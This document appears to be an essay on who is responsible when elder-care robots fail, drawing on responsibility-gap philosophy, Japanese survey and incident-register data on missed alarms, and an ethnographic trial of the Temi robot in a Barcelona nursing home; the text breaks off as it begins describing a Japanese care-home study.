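# Who is responsible when care robots fail: evidence from elder care and its lessons for autonomous AI assistants

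## Care robots and the idea of a responsibility gap

A care robot is a device that senses something about a person or their surroundings, decides to some degree what to do, and acts as part of that person's care. Care homes, home-care services and families use them with older people. Some monitor a bed at night and call a carer, some lift a person out of bed, and others release pills at set hours, carry laundry or respond to stroking like a pet. When a robot injures someone or an alarm fails to sound, the people involved ask who is responsible. Some philosophers think that certain machines may create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

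Research on care robots has left the matter open. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications. They listed responsibility gaps among the hazards to society and said that it was still unsettled who answers for a robot's actions. They also cautioned that much of the discussion rests on speculative hopes and fears. That is a good reason to look at what happened when actual devices failed, but "care robot" and "responsible" each have several meanings that need to be separated first.

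### What counts as a care robot

The international standard ISO 8373 defines a robot as a programmable mechanism that moves within its environment and has some autonomy, meaning it can use sensor readings and its current state to do its task without human intervention. *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, uses this definition as a guide. A sensor mat under a mattress would not count as a robot because it doesn't move.

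Japanese officials use a much broader definition. In June 2024 the economy ministry, METI, and the health ministry, MHLW (2024), widened their joint list of priority fields from "robot technology" to "technologies for long-term care". The list now has 16 items in nine areas, including wearable and non-wearable aids for moving a person, bathing aids, devices that predict when someone needs the toilet, and monitoring in facilities and private homes. Monitoring is the most widespread of these, yet the Japan Research Institute (2025), a think tank, put its use at only about 30% of care facilities. The definition affects accident figures, because a Japanese count of care-robot incidents can include a bed sensor that failed to sound an alert, which a European reader might not expect.

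Care devices vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. *Aging 4.0?* (Schicktanz and Schweda, 2021) describes a scale of automation that runs from mere tools, such as a remote-controlled bath lift, to systems that make every relevant decision without a user. A broad group of devices falls between these extremes, partly regulating themselves but still needing human decisions.

Most lifting devices have little autonomy, since a carer positions the person and presses the button. A medication dispenser follows a timetable that someone has entered. On its own, it determines only when to release a dose and, in some models, whether to send an alert if the dose stays in the tray. A monitoring device determines whether a reading from a bed, a floor or a wristband is abnormal enough to call someone. A person lying on the floor at three in the morning may depend entirely on that call. A missed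 alarm, meaning a warning that the device did not send or that reached nobody able to act on it, can go unnoticed until a carer happens to look in.

Mobile robots make more decisions on their own. The German Ethics Council describes transport systems that navigate a ward by themselves to deliver medicines and collect laundry, and these must stop for people in the corridor. Companion robots such as the seal Paro or the dog Aibo respond to touch and sound with noises and movements. They exert little physical force, and critics worry more about infantilised users and feigned affection than about physical injury.

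However, a device's autonomy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Schicktanz and Schweda warn that a robotic arm under AI control may move in ways that neither patient nor carer can predict, but also that body lifters and "smart" beds may stick in a harmful position, for instance in a power cut, which involves no autonomous decision. In both situations a human has to step in. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, expect human carers to keep working beside the machines because of the machines' limits in autonomy, navigation and mobility. Almost every device therefore has a fallback person who must act when it fails or stops.

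### One fall, several kinds of responsibility

Suppose an 86-year-old woman in a care home wakes at night and tells a wheeled robot to come to her bed. The robot comes as instructed, but when she leans on it to stand, it rolls away under her weight and she breaks her wrist.

The rolling robot, her weak legs, her command and perhaps a polished floor together caused the injury. The German Ethics Council insists that only persons bear responsibility. In its view, a learning robot may find an unexpected means to a goal, but it cannot responsibly choose the goal. Saying "the robot did it" therefore describes the accident but doesn't establish who is responsible.

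Before the fall, several people already had forward-looking responsibilities, which are duties to see that something does or does not happen. The maker, meaning the company that designs or sells the device, had to consider that frail people lean on anything of the right height. The home was the deployer, the organisation that puts the device to use. Its managers had to decide whether residents could summon the robot at night, and to tell the night carer what to do if they did. The Council divides these responsibilities among three levels: carers and care recipients, who should decide together whether to use a robot; managers and developers; and the politicians and administrators who set the conditions under which all of them work.

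Backward-looking responsibility concerns who can rightly be blamed, or called to account, for what has already happened. The woman's broken wrist does not prove that anyone neglected a duty. If the manual warned that the wheels do not lock, and the manager left it in a drawer, she can blame the manager. If the maker never issued a warning, the manager can plead ignorance, at least if there was no reason to ask.

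A manager whom that excuse clears of blame is still answerable, and owes the woman and her family an explanation of why a robot could come to her bed at night. Liability, the legal duty to compensate, is separate again, since the law can require a maker or a care home to pay without proof of fault. But Leineweber and colleagues note the risk that an older person bears the cost of property damage because the law does not assign it to the designer, vendor or facility.

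### Matthias's argument

The standard argument for a gap comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). It starts from the general premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them. It is unjust to hold someone responsible who lacked that knowledge and control.

Under this premise, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Responsibility passes to the operator with the manual, because she learns from it what the machine will do and can therefore control it. The same rule applies to a candle, whose manual is implicit. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the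 manufacturer is responsible. In a few cases, neither is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle drops into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

The argument also assumes that a learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its makers cannot specify in advance everything it will do. In a conventional program, the programmer wrote each line and can find and correct each error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so testers can only feed in examples and observe the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, further reduces the designer's control because the trials continue after delivery. The designer has to permit errors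 because the machine learns by making them. The operator cannot supervise a machine that has more information than she does or works too fast for her, and sometimes the machine is used because no human expert was available.

Matthias concludes from these premises that there is a growing class of harms over which neither the maker nor the operator had enough control to be responsible. His example closest to care is Aibo, a robot pet sold as a toy that researchers have also tried with dementia patients. Suppose an advanced version that can adjust its own gait learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a small child while galloping around the flat. The maker never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias argues that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and so must deal with the gap in its morals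 and laws.

Whether there is a responsibility gap depends largely on how much knowledge responsibility requires. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out error. Yet care work relies on such knowledge. A manager who knows that a bed sensor misses, say, one fall in fifty cannot predict which night it will fail, but can order extra rounds. Matthias also grants, in a footnote, that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning of its dangers. By the same reasoning, whoever sold the galloping toy dog might be responsible for selling a toy that could change its own gait around children. Some philosophers reject the gap outright. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2023), for example, argues that AI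 systems do not undermine our ascriptions of responsibility.

The premise about learning also limits the argument to machines that learn, which excludes hoists and dispensers that run on a timer. If nobody is responsible when one of those fails, there must be another reason.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that machine learning makes outcomes harder to predict, but they argue that responsibility gaps also arise with systems that learn little or nothing, wherever many people and organisations contribute. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and bureaucracies and companies faced it long before AI. They add that Matthias was really writing about blame, which is only one form of responsibility, and they distinguish four gaps.

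The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. A driver, a car company, a software supplier and a regulator may all contribute to an avoidable crash, and each may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this matters practically as well as morally. People with a ready excuse have less incentive to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also look for a scapegoat when their anger has no proper target.

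A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Trade secrets can create the same gap even when the engineers understand the system. In the care home, the night carer may not know why the robot rolled off, while the supplier knows but will not explain.

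Public officials have a stricter duty of this kind, because they must explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. The public accountability gap appears when an agency hands some of its decisions to software, which shifts discretion to programmers and contractors whose work few outsiders can inspect. In the cited example, private contractors in the United States could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some states used to allocate welfare benefits. A municipality that places purchased devices in pensioners' homes runs a similar risk.

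The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent future harm. Designers, managers or users may not see that they have this duty, like an IT manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are none of her business. They may also see the duty but lack the ability or motivation to meet it, like soldiers who receive a new weapon with too little training and then come under pressure from their superiors. A carer who has to work beside a robot but has never practised stopping it is in much the same position.

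This last one is probably not a gap in Matthias's sense, because somebody had a duty and did not meet it. If the carer could not have done better, the manager who skipped the training probably could. The label still describes something real and possibly common, but finding it in a care home would not show that nobody was to blame. The other gaps call for the same caution. A full and honest explanation to the family, for example, closes an accountability gap but does not settle who, if anyone, was culpable. The four gaps are linked in practice, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress, because people who expect to explain themselves tend to take more care.

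### Blame that lands on the wrong person

In a culpability gap, no one can fairly be blamed, but people may blame someone anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

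The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how this works. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew had to fly by hand. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. With the aircraft in a stall, one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Typical stories mentioned only further down that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but that this aircraft still had the old ones. Certification rules also shifted blame to the crew, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Once it had done that, any further failure counted as the pilot's.

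Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the plant's management had ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes in both cases, but argues that they took far more of the blame than their share of control justified.

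The manufacturer, rather than the technician, was blamed for the failures of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technician had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had taken place before the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones especially in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. It is uncertain how well the idea applies to elder care, where most falls are never reported in the press. If carers take undue blame there, it will come mainly from supervisors and families and through incident forms, and we cannot learn how often that happens from cases drawn from American press coverage.

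A crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, although the two can occur together. A gap exists when a fair search for someone to blame finds nobody. In a crumple zone, people stop searching too early, usually at the person closest to the machine, and overlook others who had as much control or more. Elish allows that operators may also take blame that a real gap has left unclaimed. A reprimand for the night carer therefore does not prove that the carer deserved it or that there was no gap.

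### Six questions for a failure

Accident reports and interviews with carers rarely use any of these terms, but they may well show who held the remote control or who knew that the sensor dropped out on Sundays. The questions below cover facts of that kind, mainly to test for a culpability gap. An accountability gap is easier to recognise, because it occurs when a family asks for an explanation and nobody can give one.

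| Question | Answer that counts for a gap | Answer that counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Who could start and stop the device? | Nobody could step in before the harm, and nobody had carelessly given up the means to do so | Someone could have stopped it, or chose to run it without a way to stop it |
| Who knew how it fails? | The failure was new, and reasonable testing would not have revealed it | The maker or deployer knew of it, or had complaints that called for a check |
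| Who had to respond? | Everyone with a duty carried it out, and the harm still happened | Someone neglected a duty, or a manager never assigned it |
| Who took the blame? | Every candidate turns out to have a good excuse | The blame fell, or should have fallen, on someone able to prevent the harm |
| Who paid? | The injured person bore the loss because nobody else had a duty to pay | Someone paid because of a fault of their own |
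| Who learned from the failure? | Maker and deployer investigated and still could not have foreseen it | They found a cause that was visible beforehand |

The answers about control and knowledge matter most, since those are the conditions that Matthias says learning machines remove. The answers about payment matter least, because an insurer may compensate a victim even when nobody did anything wrong, and victims of clear wrongdoing may receive nothing. The answers about what people learned from a failure are also hard to interpret, because a fault that looks obvious after an investigation may have been impossible to see beforehand.

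Blaming people for failures can also conflict with learning from them. Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, point out that holding innovators responsible for product failures makes them less willing to find out about defects. A care home that wants its staff to report every mistake may deliberately keep names off the form. Its records will then show many accidents for which nobody took the blame, but this is not evidence that nobody could have, because the records leave out who was involved.

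By these standards, a responsibility gap would be hard to show in the case of the broken wrist. The robot must have rolled away in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the home must have given sensible instructions for the night, and the carer must have followed them. The robot's own operation must also explain why nobody could prevent the fall. Otherwise, it was an accident of the kind that happens with ordinary furniture. If the manual mentioned the unlocked wheels, there is no gap, whatever name the manager writes on the incident form.

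## Accidents and near misses in 639 Japanese care facilities

In the autumn of 2020, the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, asked 1,517 care facilities what had gone wrong with their care robots. It had identified the facilities mainly from records of public subsidies, and the health ministry funded the work. It received 639 valid replies (42%), just over half of them from nursing homes. The results are in the institute's report on the safe use of care robots, *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書* (2021). The figures include bed sensors because the report uses Japan's broad official definition of a care robot.

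### How often something went wrong

The institute defined an accident as an event linked to robot use after which someone saw a doctor, even for a graze. A near miss was an event after which no one needed a doctor but which could have led to an accident. The institute's examples of near misses were falls, false alarms and alarms that failed to go off, so a resident sliding to the floor unhurt counted as one.

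In the previous year, 29 facilities (4.5%) reported at least one accident and 89 (13.9%) at least one near miss. About 7% left each question blank. The median among affected facilities was one accident and two near misses, but a handful reported many more, which raised the averages to 2.9 and 4.9. Multiplying those averages by the number of facilities that gave a count yields about 72 accidents and 370 near misses.

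The number of near misses is suspiciously small. The institute cites Heinrich's law, a rule of thumb from industrial safety that for every serious accident there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses, or about ten near misses per accident. The Japanese facilities reported about five. There is no particular reason to expect a ratio from factories to hold for bed sensors, but the institute also suspected that staff had overlooked minor events that harmed nobody.

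A comparison within the survey also suggests that facilities undercount near misses. Of the 195 facilities with a committee on the safe use of robots, 24% reported a near miss, compared with 9.5% of the other 444. Committees are unlikely to make robots more dangerous. Facilities with committees may own more devices, and some may have set up the committee after an accident, though only 13 of the 195 gave frequent incidents as a reason. People who meet regularly to discuss near misses probably also notice and remember more of them. If so, the overall figure of 13.9% is too low, perhaps by a wide margin.

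### What the facilities had prepared

The institute also asked how facilities had prepared for such events and what they did afterwards.

| Answer | Facilities | Share of 639 |
|---|---|---|
| Had no manual for accidents and near misses with robots | 537 | 84.0% |
| Had assessed no risks before introducing the devices | 260 | 40.7% |
| Discussed what to do next after a near miss | 294 | 46.0% |
| Had insurance that covered accidents with robots | 233 | 36.5% |
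| Serviced the devices regularly or had someone do so | 59 | 9.2% |
| Passed near misses on to the maker | 49 | 7.7% |
| Received information on near misses from the maker | 45 | 7.0% |

The missing manuals are less alarming than they look, because 96% of the 464 facilities with a clear internal procedure for reporting such events used their general accident procedure. A carer who finds a resident on the floor has to call a nurse whether or not a robot was involved. But a general procedure is less likely to include a reminder to check whether the sensor was on, or to save its log before someone resets it.

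Two in five facilities had assessed no risks, which is harder to excuse because many of the failures that staff later described, such as a switched-off sensor, are easy to foresee. Assigning staff to the robots seems to help. Of the facilities that had done so, 51% had planned for likely accidents when they introduced the devices, compared with 23% of those that had not.

Of all the facilities, 7.7% passed near misses to the maker, but most had none to pass on. Still, the makers' replies suggest that they heard little. The institute wrote to 69 makers and 23 answered. Of these, 13 had never heard from a facility about an accident or near miss with the device in question. All 23 ran a helpline and 20 handed out manuals, but only six told their customers about near misses elsewhere, and only three attended facilities' safety meetings. A maker that hears so little may not know that its alarm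 keeps failing in the same way. Under Matthias's condition about knowledge, that ignorance would excuse the maker only if it had no reasonable way to find out, and it could have asked its customers.

Only 20 of the 195 committees told residents and their families what they had concluded, so answerability was weak. The insurance figure is less clear because 18% did not answer, and one interviewed facility had only heard that its general liability policy would apply. Liability law determines whether a facility must pay at all.

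The survey does not show what usually causes these failures. For each event, facilities could tick causes from a list that included the device's construction, too much trust in its performance, careless staff, poor maintenance and use with an unsuitable person, but the institute did not publish a count of the answers. The list also had no entry for understaffing, so a facility that blamed it would have had to write it under "other".

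The most serious event reported in interviews with six facilities happened about two weeks after one of them had installed a monitor. Staff were not yet used to the buttons, and the device was not running properly. They noticed too late, and a resident fell and broke a bone. The facility also said the room was a poor choice for a system that requires a carer to run there after each alert.

Other problems had more to do with the device. One monitor had a setting that delayed its alert by about five minutes, so a carer arrived to find the resident already standing. Another monitor's camera picture lagged, and once or twice staff saw a resident safely in bed who was in fact walking or had fallen. A third sometimes lost sensitivity, so staff restarted it and looked in every hour. People also forgot to restart monitors they had paused, and the only remedy one facility knew was to try to remember.

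### Four missed alarms

The Mitsubishi Research Institute used what it had learned to produce *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), a casebook of 27 short cases for care staff. The casebook presents them as reference examples, each with a suspected cause and a remedy. They are therefore weak evidence of what happened in a particular incident or who was at fault, but better evidence of whom the institute expected to act next time.

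In one case, a monitor in a resident's room had no power, and staff did not know what the resident was doing. The suspected cause was that staff only watched for alerts, because they had no procedure for checking that the device was running. The remedy was to check it at the start of every shift and after anything unusual happened in the room.

That remedy fits the cause but leaves a weakness in the system. When a monitor is silent, the resident may be asleep or the device may have failed, and a carer at the other end of the corridor can't tell which. The maker could have fitted a receiver that sounds when it loses contact with the sensor, and the manager could have asked for one before buying. The paper mentions power cuts caused by lightning, and a check at nine in the evening won't catch one that happens at two in the morning.

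In another case, a carer checked a smartphone's volume before the night shift and put the phone in a trouser pocket. The volume button got pressed while the carer was helping someone, and the next alert made no sound. A resident was later found on the floor beside the bed. The paper recommends buying a pouch for the phone and telling all staff to use it, and one of the interviewed facilities had done much the same.

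This carer was the fallback and had made the check that a careful colleague would make. A pouch is cheap and may well work, but the alert's designer could have locked the volume during a shift, or repeated the alert on a colleague's phone when nobody responded. The economy ministry's specification for monitors, reproduced in the casebook, already calls for devices that can inform several carers at once. The manager could also have tested for this, although alerting a colleague only helps if one is on duty.

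The third case concerns a body-worn sensor that predicts when someone needs the toilet and sends its data through a relay, a small box that connects it to the network. Staff put the sensor on a resident, but it had never paired with the relay, so no notification came. The suspected cause was that the relay was too far from the sensor or out of Wi-Fi range. The remedy was to check the lamp before putting the sensor on, since it flashes green if pairing has worked and alternates between red and green if it has failed.

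Whoever positioned the relay made the mistake, perhaps weeks earlier, but the carer at the bedside now has to catch it every time. A supplier could have prevented it by testing the signal in each room at installation, yet only nine of the 23 makers in the survey said that they installed devices while going through safe use with staff. An app that warned staff when no data arrived might also have helped. This seems feasible, since in another case in the book, the app for a sensor of this type warns staff when the wearer takes it off.

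In the last of the four cases, the monitor sent an alert and a carer went to the room, but the resident had already lost balance and fallen. The study attributes this to the lack of any arrangement for staff to respond immediately to every alarm. For residents who get up quickly, it suggests changing the timing of the alert or the layout of the room.

An earlier alert may give a carer an extra minute, but it doesn't free one who is holding someone else upright in the bathroom. The suspected cause was how the work was organised, and the remedy doesn't change that. Only the manager could have changed the rota or decided who covers for a busy colleague, and the manager works within staffing rules and fees set by the government.

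Elsewhere, the casebook warns that investigations often stop at staff inattention, and it recommends examining rules and surroundings instead. Yet three of these four remedies give the carer something more to check or wear. They assign most of the responsibility for preventing future accidents to the person closest to the device, who may then be the obvious one to blame when a check is missed. This is not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because the casebook itself blames nobody.

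None of the four cases looks like a responsibility gap. The failures were ordinary and foreseeable, and someone other than the carer could have done something about each one. No device had learned a behaviour that surprised its maker. However, a book meant to teach prevention is more likely to include accidents that people can prevent than failures that nobody can explain.

### Fewer extra carers at night

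The case of the late carer became more important in 2021, when the government revised the fees it pays for care. Nursing homes can earn a supplement for having more night staff than the minimum. Yukio Honda, who chaired the survey's expert committee, explains in the foreword to the institute's casebook that the revision added a tier for homes with monitors, lowering the extra staffing they need from 0.9 to 0.6 of a person. To qualify, a home must have monitors for all residents, use intercoms or similar technology, have safety arrangements in place and take steps to lighten its staff's workload.

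Monitors that show who is asleep can let carers skip some of their rounds and go where someone needs them, and intercoms let them call for help. But alarms also create work at times carers can't choose. Suppose, as an invented example, that a carer who is alone at night spends 20 minutes of every hour with a resident she cannot leave. If alarms come at random, a third of them will come when nobody is free. With two carers who are equally busy, independently of each other, the share drops to a ninth. A monitor therefore cannot fully replace a second carer. The casebook makes a similar point about bathing aids, which allow one carer to do the work of two but leave only one person to watch for danger.

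The survey took place before the change, so it cannot show whether the new tier led to more falls. But the change does affect who should answer for a late response. If a home meets the official staffing level and every carer is busy when the alarm sounds, it would be unfair to blame the carers. The family could reasonably ask the manager why they considered that level enough for these residents, and ask the health ministry what evidence it had for the lower figure.

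### Reports since 2023

The Techno-Aid Association, a Japanese foundation concerned with assistive devices, now collects reports of accidents and near misses for the health ministry. Its summary, *都道府県等を通じて、情報収集した事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, covers 456 reports from April 2023 to March 2025. The reports cover all kinds of assistive devices, and 160 involve wheelchairs. Another 40 involve monitors that warn staff when a resident leaves the bed or wanders off, and they show that the failures of 2020 evidently continued. In eight of those 40, the monitor failed to detect a resident getting up, and the resident nearly fell. In six more, someone had forgotten to switch the monitor on, and staff noticed the wandering late.

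Across all devices, the reports include one death, 116 serious injuries and 169 minor ones. In 102 cases nobody was hurt, and in 68 the outcome is unknown. The summary gives no separate injury figures for monitors.

The Techno-Aid Association's *福祉用具「事故・ヒヤリハット」情報の活用*, a guide to the register, defines an accident as a death, or an injury or illness that needs a doctor or probably would. A near miss is any dangerous use or situation that could lead to an accident. The register in principle leaves out events that the product itself caused, but it includes those that are unexplained, still under investigation or clearly due to bad maintenance or wear. Because of this selection rule, finding mostly human error in the register would not show that makers are seldom at fault.

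Product accidents appear in another summary, the Techno-Aid Association's *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, which covers 75 events that government bodies published over the same two years. Mobility scooters account for 22 of them and electric beds for 20, and 33 people died. It names no category for monitors. This may be because a bed that traps someone is plainly involved in the injury, while a sensor that fails to raise an alarm before a resident falls is easy to overlook, and the record may only show the fall.

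The health ministry's published cases have become somewhat better at spreading responsibility. Its *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), a collection of 11 cases, opens with two failed monitors. In one, a mat that detects when someone leaves the bed had lost its connection to the nurse call, and staff were slow to notice that the resident was wandering. The collection lists three possible factors: someone had paused the connection and forgotten to restore it, the device did not show clearly whether it was on, and the home had no set procedure for checking the system when a new resident arrived. One suggested remedy is a different sensor or way of working that would make it unnecessary to pause the alarm.

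In the other case, a cord had come out of the socket. The listed factors include a worn connector, a cord lying where people walked and a plug hidden behind the bed. The failure is almost the same as that of the unpowered monitor of 2021, but more than one possible cause is now listed. The Techno-Aid Association's online case list uses the same scheme, sorting factors under person, device, environment and management. For example, it attributes a wheelchair's weak brakes partly to a person who did not notice them and partly to a home that never checked the tyres.

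The ministry says that experts analysed and reworked the reports to produce these cases, and that no case reproduces an event with a particular device. The association published a newer collection in March 2026.

In November 2025, the health ministry issued new guidance on accidents in care facilities, *介護保険施設等における事故予防及び事故発生時の対応に関するガイドライン*, which updates a guideline for nursing homes from the 2012 financial year. It makes preventing accidents a duty of the facility's manager. The ministry advises facilities not to depend entirely on technology, which it treats as a tool to support the experience of staff. It also acknowledges that accidents tend to happen when staff are busiest, such as at mealtimes or when everyone gets up, and that a facility may not have enough people to prevent them. Its suggestions include hiring care assistants and paying outside firms to clear away meals, which may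 help in the morning but do little to help staff respond to an alarm in the middle of the night.

The ministry says that reports of accidents and near misses exist to improve care, and that staff who expect a scolding will avoid writing them. It advises facilities to treat an accident as a problem of the whole organisation. It also says the manager should give residents and families an accurate explanation, and staff should not offer their own guesses. This sensibly separates the duty to explain an accident from blame for it. But the explanation can only be as accurate as the investigation, and a manager who chose the monitor and set the rota may not be the best person to investigate.

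### What the counts leave out

Reporting to the register is voluntary, so its totals depend on what people choose to report. The association received 326 reports in the first year and 130 in the second, but accidents are unlikely to have fallen by more than half. Reports in which nobody was hurt dropped from 82 to 20, while reports of serious injuries fell only from 67 to 49. Apparently people kept reporting serious injuries but largely stopped reporting incidents in which nobody was hurt, which are the most useful for prevention.

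Facilities also disagree about what to report. One facility interviewed in 2021 said its transfer device sometimes bumped into the toilet door or a wheelchair, but it did not count a light bump as a near miss. Another deliberately named the device when it reported accidents to the authorities, because it wanted officials to know how robots were being used. If naming the device takes a deliberate decision, other reports of robot accidents probably never mention the robot. Missed alarms are especially likely to go unreported, because staff may never learn that an alarm should have gone off if the resident gets back into bed unharmed.

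The 4.5% could also be too high, because facilities that had had an accident may have been more willing to answer a survey about safety. Since 58% of facilities did not reply, nobody can tell how large this effect was.

Even perfect reporting would not show whether robots make care safer, because the institute surveyed only facilities that had them. It did not ask how many residents fell in comparable facilities without monitors, or in the same facilities before they bought any. Nor did it relate the accidents to the number of devices or nights of use, so a facility with one sensor counts the same as one with a hundred. The ministry's guideline cites a 2021 statement by Japan's geriatric society and an association of care facilities that not every fall results from negligence, and notes that some falls happen whatever staff do. Some of the falls in the survey would presumably have happened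 without a robot.

Nobody counted the benefits either, such as the nights when an alert brought a carer in time. A home that removed its monitors because they sometimes fail might end up with more falls. A fair test would follow similar homes with and without monitors, count every fall per resident per night, and check the device's log after each fall to see whether it had sent an alert and how long the carer took to arrive. It would also have to record how many carers were on duty, because if a home installed monitors and cut its night staff in the same month, the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.

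## Robots in care homes in Barcelona, Japan and Austria

Surveys and incident forms record falls and failed alarms, but they seldom record who restarted a frozen robot or who decided to stop using it. Several researchers who spent weeks or months observing care homes and hospitals saw staff take on unplanned work to keep robots running, restrict which residents could use them and, quite often, abandon the robots.

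### Seven weeks with Temi

A nursing home near Barcelona tested Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, from mid-April to early June 2023. Temi recognises speech and faces and can find its way around a room. Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech (2026) describe the trial in *Placing a Robot*. Their university group was a partner in the project, along with a robotics company, the home and a coordinating non-profit. Ramirez-Nethersole observed the trial about two days a week, for five hours at a time, but people often expected her to help with the robot too.

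The partners had agreed in advance that Temi would remind residents of mealtimes, take part in the weekly music session, chat, and give the news and weather. The home's professionals decided where to test it and with whom. They gave priority to residents in better health, so the robot went to the sections for more independent people, and thirty women took part. Care workers explained the project beforehand, and the women and their families signed a plain-language statement. Nobody had to interact with Temi, but the women could hardly avoid it because it stood in the main dining hall, where they ate and spent their free time.

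Choosing healthier residents was a sensible precaution because the robot drives itself among people who may be unsteady on their feet. It probably also made the trial easier than ordinary use, since frailer residents would have needed more help.

Two roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall while residents, carers and researchers looked on. One resident asked the robot, Temi, to sing or dance, and a care worker had to explain that it couldn't. The map used one colour for areas where the robot could move and another for objects in its way. The roboticists also set a charging point behind the carers' desk and seven reference points around the room.

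From then on, the tables and chairs had to stay in place, because even a small change could disrupt the robot's navigation. Nobody knew at first whether Temi would recognise wheelchairs as obstacles, but they caused no problems. The map stayed accurate mainly because the home kept a strict routine, with assigned seats and fixed mealtimes.

Temi could sense its surroundings and move without anyone steering it, but only as long as people made sure the room matched its map. This duty is easy to overlook. For example, if a visitor pulls up a chair to sit beside her mother, someone has to notice and put it back.

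### One caregiver's extra work

After installing Temi, the roboticists came back only twice to reprogram the robot on site. Six care workers rotated through the shifts. A nurse was assigned to monitor how Temi was working, but one caregiver handled most of the technical problems. She programmed the robot's dialogue remotely while residents were talking to it, dealt with frequent glitches, encouraged residents to try it and rephrased their questions when it didn't respond. When she was busy with her ordinary work, Temi did nothing for long periods.

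One morning the caregiver switched Temi on and went to work in another part of the building to see what would happen without her. A few minutes later, a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie and asked her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". The robot had started following someone around the room and was not responding to commands. The caregiver later told the story with some humour, and the researchers mention no injury.

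Ramirez-Nethersole and colleagues conclude from this that nobody in a nursing home wants a fully autonomous robot, and that one would be impractical there. They see autonomy as a property of the people, furniture and machine together. They may well be right, but a single incident can't establish that. It does show that this robot was not ready to run in that room without someone who knew how to stop it. Under the Japanese definitions, the event would probably count as a near miss, since an older person with a robot close behind her could trip. The researchers give no technical cause and do not mention any investigation.

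If a resident had fallen, the caregiver would have been the obvious person to blame because she had left the robot running on purpose, so there would have been no gap in responsibility for the fall. But her colleague in the dining hall called her instead of switching Temi off, which suggests that nobody there knew how to or felt entitled to. Either way, the home depended on one person who might be in another room, on another shift or on holiday. The company could have shown all six care workers how to stop the robot, and the manager could have insisted on it. This resembles what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

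Temi caused a different problem in the music session. The woman who ran it usually had the residents form a circle, took their hands and moved them to the rhythm, and asked everyone to hold hands for the last song. With Temi there, she had to stay beside the robot to operate it and could no longer hold anyone's hand. Temi was supposed to enhance the session but had taken away one of the best parts of it, so the robot was dropped.

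Temi did little better at conversation. Residents asked when they could go home, or whether the robot knew that they cared about it, but almost never got an answer. Sometimes Temi responded to small talk as if someone had asked for medical or emergency help. One resident remarked that it "doesn't have time for chit-chat". Temi seemed to work better for video calls with relatives, perhaps because the calls added something new instead of inserting the robot into an activity that already worked.

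Over the seven weeks, carers and residents became less sure what to do with Temi, and it ended up spending most of its time switched off at the back of the room. One resident thought it had been lost. When Ramirez-Nethersole asked for interviews, most of the women declined. They said the robot had nothing to do with them, or they feared saying something ignorant about it. Two eventually agreed, on condition that she not record them and that she let them check her notes.

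The researchers call this abandonment and interpret it as linked to the residents' fear that their families have abandoned them, though they don't claim that the robot and the residents are in the same position. They also warn that people who know they are in a pilot may want it to succeed. If that affected anyone in Barcelona, reactions would have been even less enthusiastic in ordinary use. But the paper covers only the first seven weeks of a one-year project, so people there may have found a better use for Temi later.

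### Extra work in other trials

The anthropologist James Wright saw similar problems in a publicly funded care home in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, which he calls Sakura. His book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) draws on seven months there and three months with engineers at the national institute that ran Japan's main programme for developing care robots. The home tried three robots for six weeks each. In a 2019 article about Sakura, Wright counted 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents were much frailer than the women who tried Temi. Their average age was 89, more than half used wheelchairs, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability.

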